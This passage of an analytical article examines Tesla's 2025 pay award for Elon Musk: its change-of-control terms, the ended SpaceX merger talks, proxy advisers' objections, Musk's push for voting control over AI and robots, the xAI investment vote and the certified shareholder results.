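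Much therefore depends on how independent the directors are. "These are not independent decision makers," Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told Ewing. She cited the Delaware decision against the 2018 award, in which the judge found that many directors were too close to Musk or owed their wealth to him. At the time of the 2025 vote, the board included Musk's brother, Kimbal, and several of Musk's longtime friends and business associates. Denholm called the board "very active, very independent". The requirement for disinterested directors probably excludes Kimbal from these decisions, but it may not exclude Musk's friends. If investors thought a decision was absurd, they could still sell their shares, which would make the remaining market value milestones harder to reach.

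### A change in control

If control of Tesla changes, the operational milestones and the market value averages no longer apply. The directors multiply the number of shares outstanding just before the deal by the latest closing price or the buyer's price per share, whichever is higher. Musk earns every tranche whose market value milestone this figure reaches. Those shares vest at once, and he forfeits the rest.

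A change in control usually means a person or group gains more than half the votes. It can also mean that someone buys at least half of Tesla's assets, or that directors the old board did not endorse replace most of its members within a year. The disinterested directors decide whether a change in control has occurred.

The agreement is less clear about whether the offset applies after a takeover. Read literally, its formula covers only shares that vest on the two ordinary vesting dates, not those that vest early. But the agreement's stated aim is to pay Musk only for growth in the share price since the grant, so the directors would probably deduct the offset anyway.

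### The SpaceX merger talks

This part of the agreement drew attention in October 2026, when Musk called a merger between Tesla and SpaceX a good idea. Both boards had set up special committees. According to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*, SpaceX's committee was to evaluate a combination, while Tesla said its own was for "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX.

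If SpaceX bought Tesla, Musk could gain control of the combined company but receive little from the award, as Kirkham explained in *Musk’s pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger* (2026). Barclays analysts estimated that he would own about 37% of the combined company and have 56% of the votes, because many of his SpaceX shares carry ten votes each. That is more than the roughly 29% he would have at Tesla after earning the whole award, and he would not need to meet any of its milestones. Musk has said he wants voting control, so Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert at the University of Delaware, called the goals "irrelevant".

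Tesla was worth about $1.62 trillion in early December, so SpaceX would have had to pay a premium of about 23%, or $380 billion, for Musk to earn even the first tranche, worth about $8 billion after the offset. At that price, he would have forfeited the other eleven. The six pay experts who reviewed the plan for Kirkham thought a premium large enough to earn him more was unlikely. They also noted that SpaceX's board could revise his pay there after a merger, so he could still have been compensated for losing the Tesla award.

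If Tesla is the buyer in a large acquisition, the award's terms raise the unmet market value milestones by the purchase price. If Tesla bought SpaceX for its early December value of $1.79 trillion, the first milestone would rise to $3.79 trillion and the last to $10.29 trillion. The combined company would start at about $3.41 trillion, so it would need to grow by only 11% to reach the first milestone and about threefold to reach the last. Without the acquisition, Tesla would need to grow by 23% to reach the first and more than fivefold to reach the last.

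Buying SpaceX would make Musk's shares easier to earn but worth less, because Tesla would have to issue many new shares to pay for it. If Tesla paid entirely in stock at those prices, the full award would be worth about $445 billion after the offset when it reached the last milestone, compared with $878 billion without the purchase.

However, a purchase on those terms would probably also count as a change in control. SpaceX's owners would receive about 52% of the combined company's shares, and the agreement treats the owners of a merger partner as a single group. Musk's existing Tesla shares would add to that group's total. Musk would then forfeit every tranche he had not earned at closing. To avoid this forfeiture in an all-stock deal with one vote per share, Tesla would have had to value SpaceX at no more than about $970 billion, little more than half its market value.

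Tesla cannot meet the product goals simply by buying a company whose products could count toward them, such as a robot maker. The directors must adjust the affected goals for such an acquisition, although they alone decide by how much. The $20 billion threshold for raising the market value milestones applies to each acquisition separately, so Tesla could buy several smaller companies with stock and increase its market value without raising the milestones.

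The two companies ended the talks on 7 December 2026 and disbanded the committees. According to Reuters' *Tesla, SpaceX suddenly end mega-merger talks over valuation deadlock* (2026), they had failed to agree on terms, including valuation. Tesla's shares fell 12% after the announcement, which cut its market value to about $1.43 trillion. That value would have to rise about 40% to reach $2 trillion.

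Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, said the breakdown could be a negotiating tactic. He also noted that the proposal came from SpaceX, which Musk controls, and that Tesla's committee was able to reject it. The rejection is some evidence that Tesla's directors can refuse Musk something he wants. A decision on a Covered Event would be a different test, because no committee from another company would be bargaining for the opposite result.

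## Why investors and proxy advisers disagreed, and how the vote went

The two main proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, advise institutional investors on how to vote. On 17 October 2025, three weeks before the shareholder meeting, both recommended voting against the award. They objected first to its size, but much of the campaign was about how much control Musk should have over Tesla's AI and robots.

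### Size and dilution

ISS had "unmitigated concerns" about the award's size and design, according to Carlson and Hull's *Tesla shareholders should reject Musk’s $1 trillion pay package, ISS advises* (2025). Electrek reported that ISS warned the award would fix very high pay for ten years and leave the board little room to adjust it. ISS also objected that Musk could earn enormous sums while missing most of the milestones.

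Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) compared the award with CEO pay at other companies. Spread over ten years, Tesla's preliminary fair value estimate comes to $8.8 billion a year, close to the $9.0 billion that the chief executives of 469 S&P 500 companies received combined in 2024. The estimate was 33.5 times the value of the 2018 award when Tesla granted it, even though the top market value milestone required slower growth, 23.6% a year compared with 28.7% for the 2018 award.

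Glass Lewis objected mainly to dilution, the reduction in other shareholders' percentage ownership when a company issues new shares. It put the dilution at 11.3%, or about 1.1% a year. Stock awards for all employees combined typically cause about that much dilution each year at large US companies.

Glass Lewis's estimate for the first tranche alone, "well in the $100 billion range", is far too high. After the offset, the tranche would be worth about $8 billion, which is still nearly as much as the 469 chief executives together received in a year.

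Tesla replied in its *Schedule 14A* (2025), a filing of campaign material, that the advisers were applying "simplistic checklists" designed for average companies. Both had opposed the 2018 award, and Tesla's market value then rose twentyfold by August 2025. Tesla also noted that Glass Lewis had called the goals "lofty", and argued that dilution would come only after shareholders had made very large gains. Denholm, the board's chair, told shareholders that none of the milestones were "easy", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Chair Pushes Back Against Proxy Firms, Urges Shareholders to Support Board* (2025). Five months later, however, Tesla treated the vehicle goal as probable in its accounts.

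Tesla's attack on the advisers' competence was weaker. Both firms had sued over a Texas law that would make them disclose the financial analysis behind their recommendations, and ISS had told the court that suitable systems would take "years to develop". Tesla concluded from this that the firms could not analyse a company's finances. But a firm can do the analysis and still object to the cost of a disclosure rule, and the Glass Lewis report examines the growth and profit that each set of milestones would require.

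Tesla's *Third-Party Commentary* quotes a better case for the size of the award, made by Robert Miller, a law professor at George Mason University. If Musk added $7 trillion to Tesla's value and received $1 trillion, he would get about 14% of the gain. Miller thought that was fair unless someone else could do the job for less.

This reasoning credits Musk with the entire gain and leaves out what he would make without the award. He already owned about 12% of Tesla, not counting the interim award or the 2018 options. If Tesla reached $8.5 trillion, that stake alone would gain roughly $900 billion. Glass Lewis asked why someone with so much of his wealth in Tesla needed an unparalleled award to stay focused on it, and Musk said he wanted the voting power.

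### Control and the "robot army"

In January 2024, Musk posted on X, his social network, that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. On Tesla's results call in October 2025, he said, "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here," if investors could then oust him on the advice of ISS and Glass Lewis, which he called "corporate terrorists". A CNBC interview with Denholm, which Tesla transcribed and filed, includes the recording.

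Musk wanted a stake in the "mid-20s approximately", according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reported that he wanted enough votes to sway decisions while leaving shareholders able to remove him "if I go insane".

Denholm confirmed on CNBC that the negotiations had been "less about compensation and more about the voting influence". She said the board would have given Musk votes without the money if it could, but its advisers had found no way. Some technology companies have a class of shares with extra votes, but according to Denholm, a company can create one only before it goes public. The board instead let Musk vote shares as soon as he earned them, although he would have to wait years to own them.

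A larger stake would make Musk harder to remove. At the 2025 meeting, holders of about 69% of the shares Musk did not control voted for or against the award. If turnout were the same and Musk had 15% of the voting power, his opponents would need about 63% of the other votes cast to defeat him. If he had 29%, they would need about 80%.

Even then, shareholders could remove Musk, as he says he wants them to be able to, only through the board. They elect the directors, who choose the chief executive, but only three of the nine seats were up for election in 2025. Replacing a majority would normally take at least two annual meetings. Shareholders voted at the 2025 meeting for annual elections of the whole board, but changing the rules on directors' terms requires the support of two-thirds of all outstanding shares. A proposal to abolish that requirement failed. If Musk held 29% and voted against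 such a change, almost 94% of the other shares would have to support it.

The award would also be slow to give Musk the protection of a 25% voting stake. Glass Lewis reported that his stake would rise from 18.1%, counting the 2018 options, to 28.8% if he earned every tranche. At that rate he would need eight tranches to pass 25%, and the eighth requires a market value of $5.5 trillion. Tesla could have many robots in use by then, so the award did not solve Musk's problem if he really needed 25% before he could safely expand AI at Tesla.

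The award also does not protect anyone from misuse of Tesla's AI products by Musk himself. Denholm told Bloomberg in September 2025, in an interview that Tesla also filed, that voting rights mattered to Musk because he wanted those products to serve good ends and not "nefarious activity". But the shares carry votes whatever their holder intends. If Musk died, his earned shares would vest immediately and their votes would pass to his estate. The award does not require measures that would address misuse by any owner, such as limits on what the robots can do, outside inspection and strict rules on who can command them.

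### Retention, attention and xAI

In a letter on 27 October, Denholm told shareholders that the fundamental question was whether they wanted to keep Musk. She warned that without an award that motivated him, he might give up his executive position and Tesla could lose significant value. When CNBC asked whether Tesla would be worth half as much without him, she said it was hard to tell but that his presence carried a premium. Her fellow committee member Kathleen Wilson-Thompson called him a "talent magnet" in a campaign video and said many people joined the company to work with him.

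ISS accepted that keeping Musk's time and attention on Tesla was a main reason for the award, but found "no explicit requirements" that he provide them. Musk was then running Tesla, SpaceX, xAI, Neuralink and the Boring Company. Glass Lewis noted that Tesla had disclosed that he would not accept conditions restricting his other activities. It added that the award would let him distance himself further from Tesla, because he could step down as chief executive and still earn shares.

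A group of pension funds, state treasurers and unions wrote in an open letter that the board's "relentless pursuit" of keeping Musk seemed to have damaged Tesla's reputation and delayed goals such as full self-driving. The investor group SHARE (2025) published the letter, and the New York City Comptroller filed it for three New York pension systems as a *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025).

Denholm replied that Musk could not reach such large goals without concentrating on Tesla, and that his work elsewhere gave him ideas and motivation that helped the company. The first argument relies on incentives, but his other companies offer him incentives too. His incentive to stay at Tesla also depends on how much of the award he has earned. If he left before earning the first tranche, he would give up only the chance of future shares. If he had earned five tranches at a market value of $4 trillion,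 leaving before they vested would cost him about $141 billion.

xAI made the conflict sharper because it was also an AI company. Musk could choose which of the two got his ideas and recruits, and Tesla's shareholders had no stake in xAI through Tesla. The companies also traded with each other, and xAI incurred about $198 million in expenses under its agreements with Tesla in 2024. Denholm said their work was quite different, since xAI built large language models while Tesla put AI into physical products. But Tesla had already put xAI's chatbot, Grok, in its cars.

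Stephen Hawk, a psychiatrist and longtime Tesla investor, cited Grok in a shareholder proposal asking the board to invest in xAI. ISS called the proposal "highly unusual", partly because Musk had reportedly encouraged shareholders to submit such requests. Glass Lewis thought the board should decide. The board made no recommendation.

The proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI received 1.06 billion votes in favour and 916 million against, but it failed because Tesla counts abstentions as votes against and holders of 473 million shares abstained. Musk controlled about 509 million shares, so he cannot have abstained with all of them. He had said that Tesla would have invested in xAI long ago if the decision were his. If he voted all his shares in favour, the other shareholders opposed the investment by about 916 million to 550 million.

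Tesla said only that the board would examine next steps. In January 2026, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI the following month, so Tesla's investment became a small stake in SpaceX.

### A new direction or old promises

The award's supporters saw the AI product goals as a way to push Tesla beyond cars. Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, said the firm's forecasts for Tesla included robotaxis but very little for humanoid robots, so any progress Musk made with Optimus would be a gain beyond those forecasts. Her colleague Brett Winton argued that giving Musk more control would protect Tesla from "corporate sloth", the tendency of rich companies to stop improving their products.

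Wood also denied that the goals were easy. Raising annual profit from $11 billion to the $210 billion milestone in seven and a half years would require growth of 49% a year, and ARK had found no company that had grown that fast for that long. But this profit example does little to show that the FSD goal, which has no minimum price, or the robot goal, which has no minimum capability, would be hard to meet.

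Critics could point out that in April 2019 Musk predicted Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. The award gives him until 2035 to reach the same number. His missed prediction is a good reason to doubt his dates, but the goal is still hard, because Tesla had at most hundreds of driverless cars in September 2026. Paying only for results also protects shareholders better than paying for forecasts.

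A more serious problem is that Tesla could meet the product goals without making a profit, for example by selling robots at a loss to reach a million. Glass Lewis considered product goals reasonable but warned of "potentially perverse incentives" for this reason. It acknowledged that unhealthy finances would probably hurt Tesla's share price and delay the profit milestones. But a market value milestone stays met after the share price falls, so Tesla could pass $2 trillion first and then pursue unprofitable sales to meet a product goal.

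Safety raises the same difficulty, because the goals reward scale and have no safety condition. Denholm told Bloomberg that safety was Tesla's top priority and that FSD was safer than a human driver. To support this, she said human error caused 94% of some 50,000 annual road deaths in North America. That figure suggests how many deaths better driving might prevent, but it isn't evidence of how often FSD crashes.

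### The investors and the result

Large investors split over the award. Supporters included ARK, Baron Capital, Atreides Management and Florida's State Board of Administration, which manages the state's pension fund. Baron argued that other shareholders would benefit before Musk did. The Florida board said the award set "the gold standard for executive compensation".

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund and held about 1.1% of Tesla, announced two days before the meeting that it would vote against the award. It was concerned about its size, dilution and Tesla's dependence on one person. All five New York City pension funds also planned to vote against, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proxy Advisers Rally Investors Against Musk Pay Package at Tesla*. The open letter's signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the Swedish insurer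 Afa Försäkring and the treasurers of several US states.

The certified result was 1,892,235,822 votes for the award and 564,940,908 against, with 12,227,846 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 77% of the votes were for the award. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called the outcome a "direct and unmistakable rejection" of the proxy advisers.

No rule barred Musk from voting on his own award. Texas law does not require a shareholder vote on such a grant if informed, disinterested directors approve it in good faith. The Nasdaq stock exchange requires a vote but lets the recipient take part. Glass Lewis thought Musk should have abstained. In its 2023 survey, nearly three-quarters of investors said that executives with large stakes should not vote on their own stock awards.

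The award would have passed without Musk's votes. If he voted all 509 million of his shares in favour, including those in the interim award, the other shareholders supported the award by about 1.38 billion votes to 565 million, or 71%. Tesla reports similar support, 72% to 73%, in the two votes on the 2018 award, excluding shares held by Musk and related persons. Both advisers also opposed the 2018 award, so their opposition seems to have made little difference to overall support.

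The result also casts doubt on Musk's complaint that index funds, which hold shares in every company in a market index, just follow ISS and Glass Lewis. The three largest managers of such funds, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together held about 17.2% of Tesla, or roughly 570 million shares. That is slightly more than the total votes against the award, some of which came from other investors. The three managers therefore cannot have voted all their shares against the award, as the advisers recommended.

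Shareholders were less supportive of Ira Ehrenpreis, a director for 18 years, who kept his seat with 65% of the votes cast for or against him. Without Musk's shares, Ehrenpreis would have received about 56%.

### Lawsuits and proxy advisers since the vote

Tesla requires shareholders to own at least 3% of its stock to sue on the company's behalf, which rules out most such lawsuits over the award. Apart from Musk, only Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street held that much on their own in October 2025. A proposal to repeal the threshold won only 25% of the votes cast for or against it at the 2025 meeting.

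Proxy advisers have come under more pressure. A federal judge blocked Texas from enforcing its disclosure law against ISS and Glass Lewis in August 2025 while their lawsuits continued. In December, President Trump ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to review its rules on proxy advisers and asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether the advisers had broken competition law. Glass Lewis had already announced that it would stop offering a single standard set of voting recommendations in 2027. JPMorgan's asset management business dropped outside proxy advisers in January 2026 and began using its own AI system to help analyse shareholder votes.
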